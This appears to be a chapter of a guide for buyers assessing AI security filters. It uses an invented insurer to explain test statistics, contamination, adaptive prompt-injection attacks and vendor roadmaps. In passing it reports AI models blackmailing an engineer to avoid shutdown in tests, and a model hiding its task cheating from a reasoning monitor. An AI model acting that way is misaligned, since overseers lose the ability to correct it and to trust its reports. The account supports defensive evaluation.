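### Questions for the seller and for one expert

The insurer puts the four questions to the filter's seller. The answers, like the rest of the case, are invented:

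| Question | The seller's answer | What the insurer does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which property? | The filter returns a result before the software delivers a message | Asks whether the software also holds back the messages it flags |
| Which object? | The routing software, version 4.2 | Notes that the proof does not cover the AI model that judges messages |
| Which assumptions? | Every message enters through the seller's software | Finds that emailed claims take another route, and closes it |
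| Up to what bound? | Messages of up to 10 MB | Has the assistant refuse anything larger |

None of this took any mathematics, and the third answer exposed a gap that attackers could have used on the first day.

A serious seller should welcome such questions. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns seL4's own supporters that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes how Cryspen, which sells verified code, began rewriting its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. The insurer can also ask its seller:

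- What could still go wrong without contradicting the proof?
- Did you change the code in order to prove it, and are we getting the changed version?
- Who wrote the specification, and which people outside the company have reviewed it?
- Do you repeat the proof for every release, and how will we know if one fails?
- Can our expert have the proof files and run the checker independently?

The expert should be an engineer with experience of formal verification and no stake in the sale. The insurer asks for answers to these questions:

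- Does the proof pass when you run the checker yourself, on the version named in the contract?
- Does it contain placeholders for unfinished steps, or assumptions missing from the seller's list?
- Can all the assumptions be true at once, and are they true of our system?
- How did the seller get from the real code to the model, and could the two differ?
- What does the proof show, in one paragraph that our board can understand?

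The expert's paragraph then replaces the seller's wording in the claim register.

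## Reading a test result: sample size, false alarms and repeated attempts

Four of the seven claims in the insurer's register are demonstrated claims, and two of those are percentages from the seller's own test. Even when the seller counted honestly, such a percentage can mislead a buyer if the test was small or if attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in the test. A director can check for most of these problems with a phone calculator.

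### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a filter misses 3% of attacks. It has a 97% chance of stopping any one attack, so its chance of stopping 100 in a row is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5%. A perfect score on 100 attacks would be a lucky result for this filter, and luckier still for a worse one. This reasoning leads to a shortcut:

**If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n.**

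For 100 trials the bound is 3%, and for 3,000 trials it is 0.1%. A seller who says that fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 gets through therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no successful attacks to support the claim. The company selling to the insurer showed its document scanner catching one doctored invoice. The shortcut doesn't work for a single trial, but the full calculation gives an upper bound of 95% on the miss rate. A scanner that missed 19 out of 20 hidden instructions would still pass a one-invoice demo 5% of the time, even if the seller picked the invoice at random.

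Anthropic relied on a much larger test in August 2026, when it changed the default setting of its coding agent, Claude Code. Under the new setting, auto mode, software checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones, so the user no longer has to approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, which the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

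If all 720 attempts count as independent, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again, so ten runs of one scenario provide less evidence than ten different scenarios. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%. For a business facing 1,000 such attacks a day, the upper bound rises from about 4 successful attacks a day to about 42.

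There is a formula for cases in between. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies it to AI tests:

**Effective sample = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here m is the number of trials from each source, such as a scenario, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how alike the results of those trials are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 attempts would count as 720 ÷ 5.5, or about 131, and the upper bound would be 2.3%. Qiu tested the formula on school maths problems made from templates. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The formula underestimated this increase by 13% to 21%, so it is only a rough guide.

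Nobody can estimate ρ from the Trajectory Labs result, because every attempt ended the same way. Another test suggests that successful attacks cluster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report published with the model, describes 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The 4% bound is therefore the safer one to use. However alike the ten runs are, it limits the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

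NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of cases in a test, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all cases like them. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the margin also accounts for which cases were chosen, so two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers usually need generalized accuracy, since attackers will not limit themselves to the 72 scenarios in a test.

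The zero is also weak evidence of what auto mode adds. With auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. The system card contains a more informative comparison, though Anthropic ran that test itself. Attackers succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 81 of 129 web-browsing scenarios without safeguards and in 1 of 129 with auto mode.

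The 0.4% and the 4% apply only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs used. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in one coding environment, which would give an upper bound of 1.5%. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Software developer Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation of the 720-attempt result. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a researcher's targeted attack on auto mode later succeeded in most of a small number of runs. This result and the 720-attempt result can both be correct, because the 720 attempts did not cover every kind of attack.

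### When a test finds some failures

The seller's 90% could mean that the filter caught 45 malicious messages out of 50, or 900 out of 1,000. The second result is much stronger evidence, and a confidence interval shows by how much. This is a range around the measured rate that allows for luck in which cases ended up in the test. A director can estimate it with this formula:

**Margin = 2 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)**

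For 45 out of 50, the margin is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50), or about 8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 82% to 98%. For 900 out of 1,000, it runs from 88% to 92%. These are 95% intervals, meaning that if someone repeated the test many times with fresh cases and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a poor definition of "malicious" or for test messages unlike the buyer's own.

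The formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked it on simulated tests where they knew the true rate. With 100 test questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain, so the 3 ÷ n rule is better in that case. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which free software can calculate in a line or two of code. The insurer should ask the seller for this interval, which runs from 79% to 96% for 45 out of 50.

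Large differences are easy to recognise even with the simple formula. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The margin of error on each figure is about 2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. At the other extreme, an attack success rate in the system card rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic added a safeguard. Anthropic rightly calls this increase indistinguishable from noise, because it came from one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

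Buyers can't do this check with a percentage alone, because they also need the number of tests. Anthropic reports that auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after improvements, but not how many attacks there were. The drop could be from 12 misses to 7 in 100 attacks, or from 120 to 70 in 1,000. Buyers comparing two filters should also have both tested on the same messages, which Bowyer and colleagues note usually gives a more precise comparison.

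A seller may calculate its margin of error correctly and still leave out part of the uncertainty. NIST issued draft guidance on benchmark tests in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists purchasing among the decisions that better testing can inform. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies two sources of variation: an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different choice of questions would give a different score. The insurer can ask which of these the seller's margin covers.

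### Why most alarms may be false

Even if the seller's two percentages are exactly right, the proportion of the filter's alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is the share of messages the filter sees that are malicious. The insurer doesn't know its base rate yet, so suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is malicious. Like the rest of the case, this figure is invented.

Of 1 million messages a day, 1,000 are then malicious and 999,000 are ordinary. The filter catches 90% of the malicious ones, which is 900, and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones, which is 9,990. That makes 10,890 alarms a day, of which only 8% are real. The general formula is:

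**Share of alarms that are real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)**

If a person spends one minute on each alarm, checking takes about 182 hours a day, or 23 eight-hour shifts every day of the year. At an assumed $30 an hour, this would cost about $2 million a year, more than three times the $600,000 licence fee. The insurer could instead let the filter block messages without a check, but the filter would then block 9,990 ordinary messages a day.

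The next table shows how the workload changes with the base rate and the false alarm rate. The detection rate stays at 90%.

| Malicious messages | False alarm rate | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Share real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 18,900 | 9,000 | 48% | 315 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10,890 | 900 | 8% | 182 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 168 |
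| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,899 | 900 | 47% | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90,810 | 900 | 1% | 1,514 |

When attacks are rare, staff spend nearly all their checking time on false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% saves 150 hours a day. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would catch 90 more malicious messages but hardly change the workload. The last row uses a false alarm rate of 9%, close to PolyGuard-8B's in the *TRACE* comparison. If the seller's 1% turned out to be 9% on the insurer's messages, the insurer would need about 190 people to check the alarms.

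Test reports can hide this problem because testers often use a far higher share of malicious messages than a business would receive. If half the messages in a test were malicious, the same filter would produce 90 real alarms for every false one, and the seller could truthfully report that 99% of its alarms were real. Technical reports call the share of alarms that are real "precision" and the detection rate "recall". A precision figure is useful only if the test had about the same base rate as the buyer's own traffic.

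Frequent false alarms can also make the people who check them less careful. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In everyday use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, although most of those requests were probably harmless. The testers were trying to get other work done, so staff whose whole job is to check alarms may do better. But if the insurer's staff recognised only half of the real alarms, the filter and staff together would stop 45% of malicious messages, rather than the 90% advertised in the brochure.

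### Choosing the threshold

Most filters give each message a score and flag those above a chosen value, the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious messages but also flags more ordinary ones. The seller's 90% and 1% describe the filter at one setting. Here is how it might perform at three settings, again with invented figures and 1 malicious message in 1,000:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Malicious messages missed a day | Hours of checking a day |
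|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 4% | 30 | 682 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 100 | 182 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 28 |

Moving from the high to the medium threshold adds about 46 minutes of checking for each extra malicious message caught, and moving from medium to low adds about seven hours. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on the damage a missed message can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not overlooking strong candidates, and another about keeping out unqualified ones. The insurer could use a low threshold for messages with repair invoices, where a miss might lead to a fraudulent payment, and a high one for questions about office hours.

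A dishonest or careless seller could combine the 97% from the low threshold with the 0.1% from the high one in a brochure, although no single threshold achieves both. The insurer should ask for both rates at the same threshold. It should also ask whether the product it would receive uses that threshold by default, and whether the seller chose the threshold before or after seeing the test results.

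Some sellers avoid choosing between the two rates by quoting "accuracy", the share of all messages that the filter judges correctly. At the seller's claimed rates, the insurer's filter would be 99.0% accurate. Software that never flagged anything would miss every malicious message but still be 99.9% accurate, because 999 out of 1,000 messages are ordinary.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, however serious. The Princeton researchers point out that some failures of AI agents are harmless, such as returning a result in the wrong format, while others are catastrophic, such as deleting a company's live database. They recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. For the insurer, missing an attempt to extract another customer's medical details is far more serious than missing a rude message, so the insurer needs separate detection rates for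 the kinds of attack it fears most.

### When attackers keep trying

A detection rate usually describes a single message, but an attacker who fails can send another. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The insurer's filter misses 10% of malicious messages, so someone who sent ten different ones would have a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. The assistant might still refuse to act on a message that the filter missed.

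Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula often gives too high a figure when p is an average over many scenarios. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt, so extra attempts at the hard ones often fail. Two sets of published results show the difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how an older Claude model did on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Opus 5 system card gives results for an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

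| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success, by the formula | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, with an added safeguard | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 10% (4 of 40 scenarios) |

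The measured attack success rates over repeated attempts are lower than the formula predicts but still far higher than the rates per attempt. A buyer who saw only the 0.56% figure would underestimate the risk, because the attacker eventually broke a third of the scenarios. An attacker who learns from each failure may also exceed the formula's prediction, which assumes that attempts are independent.

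The insurer should therefore ask whether any attack success rate is per attempt or per attacker, and how many attempts each attacker had. On another test in the system card, an attacker's chance of beating Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Comparing one model's single-attempt rate with the other's 15-attempt rate would make the gap look far larger or far smaller than it is.

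The buyer can partly control the number of attempts. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If the insurer suspended an account after three flagged messages, the attacker's chance of getting a message past the filter would fall from 65% over ten tries to 27%. Attackers can get around this by opening new accounts. Some honest customers also repeatedly set off the filter, so a person should review each suspension. The insurer also needs to know whether the filter can count flags by sender, which the seller's brochure does not mention.

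## Checking whether the test resembles the intended use

The seller tested its filter on messages from a bank's customers, in English, using a version that it has since replaced. Even if it counted every message correctly, the result may be a poor guide to how the current version would handle claims letters and repair invoices. Researchers use the word validity for how well a test result supports the conclusion that people draw from it. Salaudeen and colleagues describe five kinds that matter most for AI systems. Each has a technical name, but a director can ask about all of them in ordinary English:

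| Technical name | Plain question | What the insurer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Did the test include every kind of case that matters? | Instructions hidden in invoices as well as typed messages |
| Criterion validity | Do the scores agree with a measure that people already trust? | Whether high-scoring filters also let through fewer of the attacks that fraud investigators later confirm |
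| Construct validity | Did the test measure what its name suggests? | Whether the filter recognises malicious requests, or only words such as "password" |
| External validity | Would the result hold somewhere else? | Results from insurance customers, not only bank customers |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on the score? | Whether the filter blocks customers who write in a second language more often than others |

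The seller's one-page summary leaves most of these questions open. For example, it includes nothing about documents or how the filter treats different groups of customers. Any seller would struggle to compare the score with a trusted measure, because few companies have a reliable count of the attacks that got past their defences.

### When the filter may have seen the test before

Most benchmarks are public and copies spread across the web, so developers can train a filter on the test cases, even by accident. Researchers call this leaked test data, or contamination. A filter trained on the test cases may score well by recognising them, without being any better at spotting new attacks.

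*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available filters on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 percentage points, from 56.2% on the published prompts to 49.7% on the new ones.

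These percentages are accuracy figures, so they depend on the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were, so a filter that rarely flags anything would score lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the detection rates, assuming that each filter judged the new harmless prompts about as well as the old ones:

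| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated detection rate, public prompts | Estimated detection rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard-8B did catch far fewer of the new attacks. LlamaGuard-3-8B, a filter from Meta, caught almost the same share of attacks in both sets, and most of its 26-point fall in accuracy came from the different mix of prompts. The Granite filter's detection rate also held steady, and it caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard-8B did. But it still missed half of them and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. At that rate, it would raise hundreds of thousands of false alarms a day on the insurer's messages. A small drop between old and new test cases is therefore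 a good sign only if the filter scored well to begin with.

Young's study has several limits. It used only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error on those results is about 8 percentage points, though that is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's fall. The new prompts were written for the study and may favour the kinds of attack Young expected to succeed. Many of the public prompts were also openly harmful, while the new ones tended to put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting. Qwen3Guard-8B may have done worse because it had seen the public prompts in training, because the new ones were harder, or both. Young says the results cannot prove a leak.

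A high public score did not predict a high score on unfamiliar attacks, and that matters more to the insurer than the cause. The style of the new prompts also matters, because somebody trying to defraud an insurer would probably write a polite, businesslike message. Across all ten filters, 87% of the harmful requests with a corporate setting got through, although the test included only 28 such prompts.

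A buyer can avoid leaked test data by writing new test messages and keeping them private. Once the seller has used those messages to adjust the filter, they are no longer a fair test of it.

### When attackers adapt

Real attackers study a defence and look for a way around it, and using new test messages doesn't reproduce this. In an adaptive test, the attackers change their approach in response to the product. Many published tests instead use a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed.

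A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail when attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attackers who could adapt beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against two of the defences, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

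Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The work included an online competition with more than 500 participants. In one part of the comparison, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and chose the method most likely to defeat each defence, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how many malicious messages would get past a product in an ordinary week. They tested whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort that would take. But their results show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

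Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, gave attackers a much smaller budget. They had three commercial AI models attack and defend in 21 simulated tasks, such as sorting support tickets. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of the last. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%, and the rate was still rising when the contests ended.

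Some of that increase could have come from having more chances, as the formula for repeated attempts would predict. The researchers therefore compared attackers who could see their earlier attempts with attackers who could not, giving both groups 15 tries. The attackers who could learn won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. The comparison was small, covering three of the tasks, but the gap is too large to put down to luck. A seller who only repeats the same attacks has therefore not run an adaptive test. For any clean record, including the 720 failed attempts against Claude Code, a buyer should ask whether the attackers could change their approach between tries.

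Old attacks also transfer poorly from one product to another. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally defeated, but only 12% of the time against the other models. A seller that tests its filter with attacks collected from other companies' products may therefore overstate how well the filter works. Attackers need to develop their attacks against the product that the buyer would receive.

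In a separate comparison, attackers succeeded less often when the defender remembered earlier messages (17 of 54 contests) than when it treated each message as new (31 of 54). The defenders were AI models doing a task, so the figures may not carry over to filters. Still, the insurer has a reason to ask whether its filter looks at the whole conversation or scores each message separately.

These contests were simulations in which the models could not use real tools, and most pairs of models competed only five times on each task. The attackers were AI models that may refuse to try some strategies, so skilled human attackers might do better.

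### Do ordinary attackers need that much skill?

Attackers can do harm without much skill, although a seller might fairly object that few of the insurer's attackers will have the skill or resources of a research team. Strong defenses would be wasteful for a chatbot that only gives out office hours.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, provides evidence about ordinary attackers. The group studied AI chat logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed and found that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers got the models to comply, and the researchers found no sophisticated techniques for evading the safeguards. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which reported the findings in August, describes hackers of all skill levels using AI to develop attacks.

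Skill mattered much more for what the attackers achieved afterwards. Novices built harmful tools that worked poorly, and could not improve them, while experts built very capable ones.

This evidence concerns the refusals that developers train into AI models, and a separate filter might have stopped some of the same requests. The records also come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and Cisco Talos does not report what share of all attempts succeeded. The models resisted in several cases, and one attacker then switched to a model without safeguards. Switching would not help somebody trying to defraud the insurer, because only the insurer's assistant can approve the claim.

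AI may also reduce the skill needed for an adaptive attack. The attackers in Jain and colleagues' contests were AI models that anyone could buy access to, so a person with little expertise might use one to adapt an attack.

The insurer should therefore ask for results from both a fixed-attack test and an adaptive one. The fixed test shows how well the filter handles well-known tricks, which may make up most of the attacks it receives. The adaptive test shows what could happen when an attacker thinks the reward is worth several hours of work. A fraudulent repair bill for thousands of dollars could easily be worth that, so the insurer should give the adaptive result more weight for messages that can lead to a payment.

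### When the score improves but the product does not

After a disappointing test, a seller will usually improve the product and test it again. The second score may be higher because the product is better, or because the seller has fixed only the cases in the test. Research on AI models shows that a higher score on the tested cases can greatly overstate how much a model has improved overall.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a serious fault in its models, some of which behaved badly in tests built around fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained an older Claude model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. The best version of this training cut the rate of bad behaviour in the tests from 22% to about 3%, and more of it cut the rate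 to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits that used different situations. The researchers call it risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

Training that looked less like the test worked better. Teaching the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own improved its results on the original test just as much, with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model also did better in an audit. So the underlying fault can be fixed, but only a test with unfamiliar cases can show that someone has fixed it.

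If the filter misses ten messages in a trial and the seller fixes it, the insurer should test the new version with ten different messages of the same kind, because resending the original ten would show only whether the filter now catches those.

An average can also improve while the problem that matters most to the buyer stays the same. Jain and colleagues gave the defending models an extra paragraph of instructions on which information to trust. Across six tasks, successful attacks fell from 110 in 270 contests to 70 in 270. The attacks stopped working in two of the tasks, but in a task where the model had to protect a password, attackers won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. An insurer worried about the theft of customers' details would not have benefited from the better average.

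Sometimes a measure stops working. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some monitors check this reasoning for trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental training run that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating on tasks became 61% less common during training. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. But signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

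A buyer of a monitor should therefore ask whether the seller checked what the AI system did, or only what the system wrote about its actions. The number of alarms a filter raises can also mislead. If the insurer's filter flags fewer messages after an update, the attackers may have given up, or the new version may be missing more attacks. The insurer could find out by regularly sending the filter malicious test messages and counting how many it catches.

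### When the setting changes

A product can do well in one setting and badly in another even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Workado sold software that judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found the software only 53% accurate on general text (a coin toss would score about 50%).

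According to the FTC, the model inside the product had learned to classify only academic writing, although Workado said its training material also included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. But the FTC's account shows how a figure that might be reasonable for student essays could badly mislead someone checking marketing copy. The insurer could have the same problem with a filter that its seller tested on a bank's customers. People write to a bank about card payments and to an insurer about accidents, injuries and deaths, so a filter tuned to a bank's messages might flag a distressed account of a violent crime as a threat.

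With legal research tools, the wording of the claim mattered as much as the setting. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its Lexis+ AI product. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI and two products from its competitor Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. They still did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no legal database to search.

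The advertised claim covered only the linked citations, while the measured rates cover the whole answer. A linked citation can lead to a real court case even when the tool's answer misdescribes what the court decided. Magesh and colleagues counted such an answer as a hallucination, and most lawyers would probably agree, because a real case that does not support the argument is little help in court. A buyer who thought "hallucination-free" applied to the whole answer would have expected far more than the vendor promised.

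Some of the test questions were deliberately difficult, including ones that rested on a false assumption, so a lawyer asking routine questions might have seen fewer errors than the measured rates suggest. The tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since then. A law firm choosing a tool today would need to test the current versions with questions from its own practice.

The intended use includes how the buyer configures the product. Young also tested five filters with seven sets of instructions. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point. If the seller's engineers tuned the filter for the test and the insurer installs it with the standard settings, the insurer may get a noticeably different result.

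### Questions for the seller

Salaudeen and colleagues want developers of AI for critical uses such as healthcare to state which claims their tests are meant to support, and why the tests are good evidence for them. A buyer can ask for the same statement, and then for answers to these questions:

- Where did the test messages come from, and could the filter have seen any of them during training?
- How did the filter do on messages written after you finished building it?
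- What share of the messages in each set was harmless?
- Could the attackers see the filter's responses and change their approach? How many tries did they have?
- Who were the attackers, and did they work on the version and settings that we would receive?
- Which kinds of attack succeeded most often, and how many of each did you try?
- Have you adjusted the filter since the test? If so, did you test it again with different messages?
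- Which of your other customers is most like us, and what detection and false alarm rates has it measured?

In the invented case, the seller replies that half of its malicious messages came from a public benchmark and that its staff wrote the rest. Nobody tried to adapt the attacks. The seller has no other insurance customers, but it offers to run an adaptive test on the current version. The insurer accepts and asks that the attacks include instructions hidden in repair invoices. Until the results arrive, the insurer keeps the 90% figure in the register as a demonstrated claim and adds "fixed attacks, half from a public benchmark" to the claim's conditions.

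## Judging plans, roadmaps and research-stage companies

The insurer's register has one planned claim, that the filter "learns from every new attack". One of the seller's engineers expects the feature next spring. Nobody can test it before then, but the insurer can agree now on what would count as delivering it. An investor in a young research company has the same problem on a larger scale, because most of the money pays for work that nobody has done yet.

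### Turning a plan into a milestone

A buyer can check a plan once it has a date, a result that somebody can measure, a named judge and a stated consequence of failure. The insurer rewrites the seller's promise like this (the details are invented):

| | The seller's version | The milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Next spring" | 30 April 2027 |
| Result | "Learns from every new attack" | Two weeks after the seller receives 50 attacks that the filter missed, the filter catches at least 40 out of 50 new variations on them and still flags no more than 1% of ordinary messages |
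| Judge | Nobody | A testing firm named in the contract |
| Consequence | None | The insurer can leave without a penalty and keeps the part of the fee it has held back |

The new variations and the limit on false alarms stop the seller from passing by memorising the original 50 attacks or by flagging more of everything.

The pass mark needs thought too. If the insurer demanded 45 out of 50, a filter that catches 90% of such variations would still fail 38% of the time by chance. With a pass mark of 40, that filter would pass 99% of the time, while one that catches only 70% would pass 8% of the time.

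Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a concrete milestone. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The test of success would be a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of success because this was a research problem. A buyer can ask a seller how confident it is of meeting its own milestones.

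In October, Anthropic reported that it had finished early. Its automated system tried the same 8 questions as the human participants against 3 generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons. It did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty had taken weeks or months.

This result is clear, but Anthropic assessed it itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the roadmap's goals are not binding and that the company sets them, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. That may be good enough for a company planning its own work, but a buyer needs someone independent of the seller to judge progress.

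An independent judge matters even more when failure is expensive. Anthropic's earlier safety policy required costly safeguards, or a pause in development, once its models reached certain levels of capability. According to Williams and Freund, the company later argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached those levels. A seller that would lose a large payment by missing a milestone has a similar incentive to declare that it met the milestone.

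### Rewriting a vague commitment

Many published plans are much vaguer than this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 AI companies' policies for preventing catastrophic harm from their models. They scored each policy against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's policy highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%.

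Vague wording accounts for some of the low scores. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate". Some set a threshold of "meaningful uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) without stating how much help is meaningful. None gave a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

Commitments can also weaken from one version of a policy to the next. Google DeepMind once stated in its policy that its case for a model's safety "will be updated" through red-teaming and new analysis of threats. The next version changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

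Suppose the insurer's seller offers a similar sentence: "We may update the filter if deemed necessary." The insurer should ask whether "may" means "will", what would make an update necessary, who decides and how soon the update would arrive. The answers could produce this version:

> If the filter catches fewer than 80 of 100 new malicious messages in the named testing firm's monthly test, the seller will release an update within ten working days. After that deadline, the insurer will pay no fee until the filter passes a repeat test with different messages.

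A commitment can have a clear date and still be vague about the result. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which sets a date but gives no measure of progress other than the company's own satisfaction.

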